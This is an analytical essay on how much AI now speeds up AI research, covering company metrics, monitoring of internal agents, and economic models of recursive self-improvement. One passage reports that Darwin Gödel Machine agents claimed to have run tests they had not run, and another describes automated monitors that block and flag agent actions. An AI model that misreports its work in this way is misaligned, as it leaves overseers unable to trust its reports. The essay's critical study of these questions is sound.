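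This is good evidence that the models improved, because the task and the scoring stayed the same and running time is hard to fake. But as Anthropic itself warns, it is poor evidence about how much faster the company can train its real models. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Google's engineers had already worked on the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, and a gain of 23% was worth reporting in that case. The human figure also describes roughly one day's work, and people might get well beyond 4× in a week.

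Anthropic concludes that Claude has become superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. That is a fair reading if it is limited to clearly defined experiments. Claude didn't choose the program, the goal or the checks, so the test belongs with the automatically scored experiments in Section 4.

A good result in a small experiment may also not hold in a large one. In Anthropic's project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while the two researchers closed 23%. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

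### Can Claude choose the next step?

Agents in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues did the engineering but made poor choices about what to try next, so tests of how well agents make those choices matter more than counts of how much code they write. Anthropic reports two such tests. In the simpler one, a Claude model reads records of staff coding sessions and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months.

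One such task arose when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. The diagnosis was useful, but the engineer had already made the most important judgement by deciding that the crash was worth investigating. Staff also choose which problems to give Claude, so its success rate on those is a weaker guide to how it would do on the problems they keep.

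The other test concerns judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments, from sessions between January and March 2026, when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, a difference of about 17 comparisons.

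The 64% win rate does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose these moments for the researcher's poor choices. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote. If every decision were one of these two kinds, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor, which seems unlikely for a successful research team. The 64% is better evidence that Claude could provide a second opinion, provided that someone can tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

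The improvement between November and April could still matter a great deal. Anthropic argues that choosing research directions may be an ability like any other, which models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that inspired ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on models acquiring an ability they have not yet shown. But it also takes judgement to decide what to scale up and whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery, and a wrong decision about a large training run can waste months of computing.

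### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to give the public a view of work that only the companies can see. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads," it can do most of the task while a person supervises.

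By August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4. None was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 requires an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

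The index counts work only once it crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement can push a lot of work across at once. If Claude could do just under half of many tasks in February and just over half in August, a measure of "most of the task" would jump even though Claude's contribution had grown only slightly. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. Conversely, Claude could get much better at tasks already at AL4 without changing the index at all.

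The list also uses tasks from July, when agents had already changed what Anthropic's staff worked on. Some of these tasks may exist only because agents made them easy enough to be worth doing. A list drawn up in February would have contained different tasks and might have given a different trend.

Claude's ratings of its own work could be too high, though nothing shows that they are. An AI rater relies on written records, many of which agents write themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and ratings based on such claims would give the agents too much credit. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Staff could check Claude's ratings by scoring a random selection of the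 categories without seeing its answers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and have them monitor measures like this one.

"Supervises" covers a wide range of human involvement too. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. These safety checks are separate from the supervision a person ordinarily gives a task they assigned. But with so many agents, people cannot be reading most of what they do.

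News coverage overstated what the index shows. The index measures who does the work, and a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work to AI without finishing any sooner. Yet Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The same article says that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the work Claude leads, so collaboration alone accounts for about two-thirds of the work.

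### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October 2025 that the company would have such an assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

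OpenAI thus set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. The definition is easy to meet because "can carry out" does not specify how often an agent must succeed. An agent that finished one three-day task in five would qualify, though few employers would accept that success rate from a human intern. Under the definition, people decide what is worth doing, and OpenAI says they still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Even the automated researcher planned for 2028 is supposed to work under human supervision, so meeting that target would not mean that AI was building its successor without people.

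OpenAI used an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help. This result is not directly comparable with METR's time horizons, because METR gives models no help.

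However, an intervention may be small. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent that then completes a day's work, she has still saved most of the day. The share of tasks with an intervention counts this the same as a task she nearly had to do herself. The number of minutes people spent on each task would be a much better measure of whether research was getting faster.

OpenAI's usage figures are even weaker evidence of output. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running five agents on the same problem and keeping the best answer uses five times the agent time but yields only one answer. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers,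 and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Use on that scale suggests that they find the agents useful, but they were not paying for it themselves.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research activity, using a list developed by Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of it. This is partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for a new one. But the pattern is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its models' largest remaining weakness is judgement in choosing goals.

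Research teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved instead. These declines may be among the better signs that agents save people time, because nobody designed these as measures of AI progress and so nobody had a reason to inflate them. They show that agents have reduced one real obstacle, though OpenAI cannot say how much faster its models improve as a result.

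### Naam's reading of the chart

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam drew a much less dramatic conclusion from OpenAI's data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September guest post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. Smith later summarized Naam's view in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writing that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. Theo Jaffee, another writer Smith cites, goes further and says that AI has not fully automated even the smaller tasks.

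Naam and OpenAI disagree more about which part of the data matters than about the data itself. OpenAI stresses that success rates rose, while Naam stresses that agents could reliably do only short tasks. Both can be right, because agents can improve at tasks that take an hour and need less help with tasks that take a morning, yet still be unable to carry a project through the weeks between an idea and a result. The improvement is enough to support the claim that AI helps to design AI. But the length of the tasks matters more to the claim that AI will soon do so alone, and on that claim Naam has the stronger argument.

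His reading also has a weakness, because researchers choose what to delegate. As their trust grows, they hand over harder problems, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome its classifier could not determine, and those may be the open-ended ones that would settle the question. The slow growth Naam later found between June and October is therefore evidence of a slowdown, but not proof.

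Automating research in short chunks may also be more useful than it sounds. Researchers at OpenAI often run several agents at once, and a person who switches between four of them may get a great deal done even if none can work unattended for long. Her attention then limits how much she can do. Naam's reading of this chart is only one premise of his larger argument that the self-improvement loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself.

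### From code to finished output

Figures for the share of code written by AI can easily mislead. In June 2024, Google engineers reported that AI was completing 50% of the characters in their code. They compared accepted AI suggestions with what programmers typed by hand, and left out anything pasted in. That October, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and a company that wanted to impress investors could have chosen the larger one.

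Pichai also gave a figure for speed, which companies report much less often than AI's share of the code. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the share at Google had passed 30%, but that the more important measure was how much faster the company's engineers worked as a result, which Google estimated at 10%. The gain in speed was about a third of the share. Both figures are Google's own, and the tools have improved considerably since then.

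The gap also appears outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. According to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The world's output of useful software almost certainly did not grow fourteenfold. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by 30%. A release is a version its makers consider ready for others to use, so it is closer to finished output than a commit.

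Before a change is released, someone has to check that it works, fits with everyone else's changes and is worth having. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and staff produced far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has Claude review code as well. After running this reviewer on past changes, the company estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. The estimate doesn't include the time people would have spent on false alarms.

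An AI company's equivalent of a release is a better model. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter, a closer measure of progress than lines of code, reached a record in August. But its computing power had also grown, which may explain the rise as much as AI agents do. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because researchers will spend a growing share of their time on work AI cannot do.

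Events in August suggest how much the supply of chips matters. OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If a laboratory already has more worthwhile experiments than its chips can run, agents that write the code for new ones will mostly add to the backlog, unless they also help researchers choose better experiments or run them with less computing power.

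### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic sells Claude mainly to people who write software, so the statement that Claude writes most of Anthropic's own code is also an advertisement. Fortune (2026) notes that the company published *When AI builds itself* while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion and urging an industry-wide pause. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raises the cynical explanation that a market leader would like its competitors to stop, but finds that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere because they have worried about dangerous AI for years.

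Even if Anthropic is sincere in its public essays, it has both a commercial and a safety motive to present Claude as powerful, because doing so could help sell Claude and persuade governments to take AI seriously. OpenAI is in a similar position. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company published its figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

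In formal risk reports, companies have an incentive to understate how much AI has accelerated their research, because admitting a large acceleration can oblige them to adopt costly safeguards. Readers who suspect Anthropic of exaggerating in its essays therefore have as much reason to suspect it of understatement in its risk reports, and outsiders have criticised it for claiming too little in them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

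The companies did publish results that weaken their own case. Outsiders know only from Anthropic's footnotes that Claude's suggestions usually lost to a researcher's good decisions, and that the 52-fold speed-up is weak evidence about real training. Anthropic also disclosed that only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. That is awkward for a company that presents itself as the cautious one, even though safety research often needs less computing. OpenAI reported how often people had to step in, which it could have left out. These admissions are better evidence that the companies reported their measurements honestly than that they measured the right things, because a company can report every number accurately and still choose which numbers to collect.

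*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic says it will publish its index regularly, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A fixed schedule would make it harder for companies to drop a measure once it stopped rising, but it would not give outsiders the underlying records. When METR examined Anthropic's private data in October, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

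## September 2026: when does AI's help compound?

Even a perfect record of AI's share of the work would not show whether its help compounds. Suppose a new model makes everyone in a laboratory twice as productive. Progress doubles in speed and, if nothing else changes, stays at the new speed. It keeps accelerating only if later, better models raise productivity again by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Good left this premise out of his 1965 argument. In September 2026, a group led by METR's Tom Cunningham turned it into a condition that a laboratory could check against its own data.

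In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up because of AI's own contribution while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, since ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case where capability, in the equations, becomes infinite in finite time.

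### Research without AI

The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method needs half the compute, *A* doubles. The training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure *A* grew about 2.5-fold a year.

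*Ȧ* is the yearly improvement in *A*, and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* describes how much adding researchers helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly improvement by 74%. The other parameter, *β*, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). With a fixed staff and any *β* above zero, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, so a laboratory has to keep hiring to keep growth steady. For example, if *β* is 1 and a fixed staff adds one unit a year to a starting efficiency of 1, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and annual growth falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%.

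The exponent 1 − *β* is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If it were above 1, past discoveries would make new ones so much easier that research would accelerate with no extra help. Economists studying industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found it well below 1.

### The added loop

AI capability, *C*, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute. Once models help with research, *C* also affects how quickly people find better algorithms, and this creates a loop: better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* raises *C* by *b*%, and that a 1% rise in *C* raises *Ȧ* by *a*%. A 1% rise in *A* then raises *Ȧ* by *ab*% through the models, in addition to its direct effect. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more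 than 1:

$$(1-\beta) + ab > 1$$

Subtracting 1 − *β* from both sides leaves *ab* > *β*, so AI's contribution must outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder.

For example, if *β* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 when *a* is 0.8, and 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 when *a* is 1.6. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year and staff and compute stay fixed.

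| | No help from AI | Weaker loop | Stronger loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the elasticities | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 18.2 months | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 27.6 months | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth doubling | 41.8 months | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |

With the weaker loop, the laboratory becomes 16 times as efficient in five years instead of more than eight. AI has made its research much faster, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. With the stronger loop, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and any number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. The curve in *AI 2027* had the same shape, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

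No real process could follow the right-hand column forever, because the elasticities would change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a temporary period above the line would be notable.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Nobody has measured *a* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that are easier to relate to data. They combine people, AI agents and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires

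$$r \times u \times s > 1.$$

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In estimates from before the rise of coding agents, efficiency roughly tripled each year, as did headcount and experiment compute, so the group sets *r* at 1.

The factor *s* links efficiency to capability, which the group measures with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to give each model a single ECI score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points, so *s* is about 6.5 using natural logarithms. The group assumes that a better algorithm raises the score as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute would.

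That leaves *u*, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. With *r* at 1 and *s* at 6.5, *u* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. By this standard, Anthropic's research would have to become at least 15% more productive when its staff switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher.

The estimate of the actual gain is much cruder. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview evenly over those 16 points. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so by this estimate each point added about 9%.

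If each point raises research productivity by 9%, one doubling of efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, raises it by about 48%. But with a return of 1 and no duplicated work among researchers, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it takes 35% longer than the last. If each point raised productivity by 20%, one doubling would raise it 2.3-fold and the next would take 12% less time.

The difference between 9% and 15% compounds quickly. The best models have lately gained about 15 ECI points a year. At 9% a point, a year's gains make research 3.6 times as productive, and at 15%, 8.1 times. The 15% break-even rate is an approximation. If the gain compounds with every point, break-even is nearer 17%, or a tenfold increase in a year. A laboratory could therefore more than triple its research productivity in a year and still fall well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

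### How uncertain the 9% is

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from staff estimates of their own productivity, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Staff also reported it for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points used with it run to the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Finally, the figure describes people's output, but research effort also includes experiments, which need chips however productive people are.

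The threshold is uncertain too. The group lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. The results below come from changing one input at a time in the group's formula. A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Input changed | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain | Loop strength |
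|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Staff are twice, not four times, as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who make up a third of research costs | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The alternatives are all plausible. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey, and an earlier study attributed roughly a third of model development costs to salaries. Replacing one published estimate with another is enough to move the loop across the threshold, so comparing 9% with 15% doesn't establish that AI is safely below it. But the most likely errors in the 9% figure would make it too high.

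An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last six points would have added about 18%. That would be enough to cross the threshold, although the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

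Research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, faster growth in effort implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

### Bottlenecks

The elasticities can also fall because AI has already sped up much of the work. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project run ten times faster, while the remaining 20% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI then does its part ten times faster again, the project takes 20.8 days. The total speedup rises only to about 4.8 times, and it can never exceed 5 because the rest of the project still takes 20 days.

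At the start, making the automated part 1% faster saves about 0.8% of the project's time. Once that part takes up only 8 of 28 days, the same improvement saves about 0.3%. A loop can therefore begin above the threshold and fall below it as AI improves, unless AI also takes over more of the remaining work.

This calculation assumes that a project needs its parts in fixed proportions. A laboratory may have some choice. It could, for example, run many cheap automated experiments instead of having people think carefully about one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, describes this choice with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, the proportions are fixed. As *σ* rises towards 1, it becomes easier to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. If AI can do a share *α* of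 the tasks, and does them without any limit on speed, a fixed staff's research can rise by a factor of at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With *α* at 80% and *σ* at zero, the limit is the same factor of 5. With *σ* at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it rises to a factor of 62. He allows values from zero to 0.83 because economists do not know the right one for AI research. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about the value of *σ*.

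#### Human judgement

Choosing what to try may be the work that is hard to automate, and agents have done poorly at it so far. METR compared what agents and people cost to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggest that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' early gains were cheap, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the low branches but cannot reach the higher ones. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

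Running more copies of an AI may not help much. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but are much less help in solving harder ones, and that the gain from extra agents shrinks very quickly. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data on this than he would like. If he is right, a laboratory cannot make up for an AI's poor judgement by running more copies of it.

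#### Chips for experiments

One estimate is that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a public product. OpenAI's backlog of experiments in August 2026 suggests that the supply of chips already limits the pace of research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who are also among Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025 to measure how far research labour can replace experiment compute, using changes in their relative price. If laboratories use much more of whichever gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. The results were inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from labour and compute being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other. One reason is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models. If a trick that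 works on a small model usually works on a large one, researchers can test it with little compute. If it often fails at scale, every serious test needs a large share of the laboratory's chips, and even a million researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

#### Data and training compute

Some researchers think that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as cleaner text and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A laboratory can probably gain from filtering old text only once. AI may be able to build new practice tasks, in which case data would be part of the feedback loop rather than a limit on it. Other researchers think that better algorithms mostly get more out of the data laboratories already have.

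A shortage of training compute could be harder to get around. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Many recent algorithms therefore provide their full benefit only in very large training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. If a laboratory with 100 units of compute raises its efficiency from 10 to 100, its capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If automated researchers then raise efficiency to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the laboratory gets more chips. The calibration instead assumed that a better algorithm is always worth as much as more compute.

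But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because laboratories kept adding chips and so had reason to look for them. An AI trying to improve itself with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university researchers already do. Past progress cannot show how well that search would go.

#### Gains that run out, and money that buys more

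Some improvements also have low limits. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's potential, better engineering can at most double its speed. If AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others eventually take up most of the training time. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the easy part of the system has improved as far as it can. Progress could also accelerate on tasks with checkable answers while broader abilities improve more slowly.

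More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that relieve the bottlenecks. This loop already operates inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration partly because building data centres takes much longer than changing code. The loop also depends on new chips, so it would not produce the purely software acceleration that could compress years of progress into months.

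### Why the estimates disagree

The case for a strong loop comes largely from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson consider a future system that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new models. Doubling its efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so whether the gains compound would depend only on the return to research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a return of 2 means doubling the research input quadruples efficiency, and that with any return above 1, efficiency grows by a larger factor than the input.

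Tadepalli collects the published estimates of this return:

| Estimate of the return to research | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025), from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025), from language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025), from computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
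| Erdil and colleagues (2024), from computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli (2026), from AI running costs and training | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, but the larger difference is that Eth and Davidson consider a laboratory where AI already does everything, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop while people still do much of the work. Both could be right, because the loop could be too weak in 2026 and strong enough once people are no longer needed. But a return above 1 would be enough only if the supply of chips for experiments did not hold back the automated researchers, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

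In Tadepalli's own model, AI's help can compound without full automation, but only if AI both gets more work out of each chip and takes over tasks quickly enough that people do not hold up the rest. Each requirement has its own return, and the outcome depends on the smaller one. The return is 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table, and 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) for the spread of automation. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws.

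Tadepalli says the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute, which could only make an explosion harder. His figure for the spread of automation comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real models succeed and fail at tasks of the same length, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. His finding that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint is more robust, since it held in 80% of the draws.

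Naam puts the loop much further from the threshold, estimating that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's research data, in which agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, while Epoch's rule of thumb for converting ECI scores into METR horizons suggested a length of around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

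These figures measure how far agents are from running research alone, not how much time they save. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates, then by Cunningham and colleagues' formula the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That is close to the lower half of what technical workers told METR, and to the 1.6 that comes from applying the fourfold gain to staff alone. Naam's range is therefore quite plausible for 2026, but it follows from a modest view of how much AI helps now, and a few more points of steep gains could make it out of date.

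He goes further in disagreeing with Eth and Davidson, arguing that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. They would, but the models already allow for them, and the question is whether AI's contribution grows fast enough to outweigh them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, likewise find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. That means *β* is above zero, but whether the loop would run away depends on how *β* compares with *ab*. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked and models went from poor to superhuman within a few years. His argument is about how good AI could become at research, and doesn't establish that laboratories would have enough chips to test its ideas.

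### What measurements could settle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop in which AI helps build better AI with a reproduction number, like the one used for an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. Watching the overall pace of progress would not be enough to tell whether this is happening, because a laboratory with more staff and chips can advance quickly while its number stays below 1, and one whose number has just risen above 1 may at first look no different from before.

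The reproduction number could pass 1 unnoticed because of the delay in the loop. If the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to return as a better working model, the extra progress from the loop takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much research the laboratory does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats this delay as a neglected factor, and finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Progress can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

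Burtsev's model also shows that studying one company may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements passing between them through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs add 0.4 in each direction. The combined number is 1.1, so the pair would amplify improvements although neither would alone. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison relies on Anthropic's staff and models, so it could miss a feedback loop between laboratories.

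A laboratory could test whether the gain per ECI point is nearer 3%, 9% or 18% by randomly giving some teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing the research they complete. This would test the fourfold claim without relying on researchers' impressions of their own speed. It would also provide evidence on the dispute between Naam and those who think the loop is nearly strong enough.

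To address the question Whitfill and Wu left open, a similar experiment could give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. An even cheaper option would be to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding a large number of AI researchers would probably achieve little too.

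To test Gundlach and colleagues' finding, laboratories would need to measure how much each new algorithm helps at several sizes of training run, and to disclose the training compute of models made since 2024, which outsiders can now only guess. Efficiency growth is also the most valuable input to measure in Tadepalli's model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

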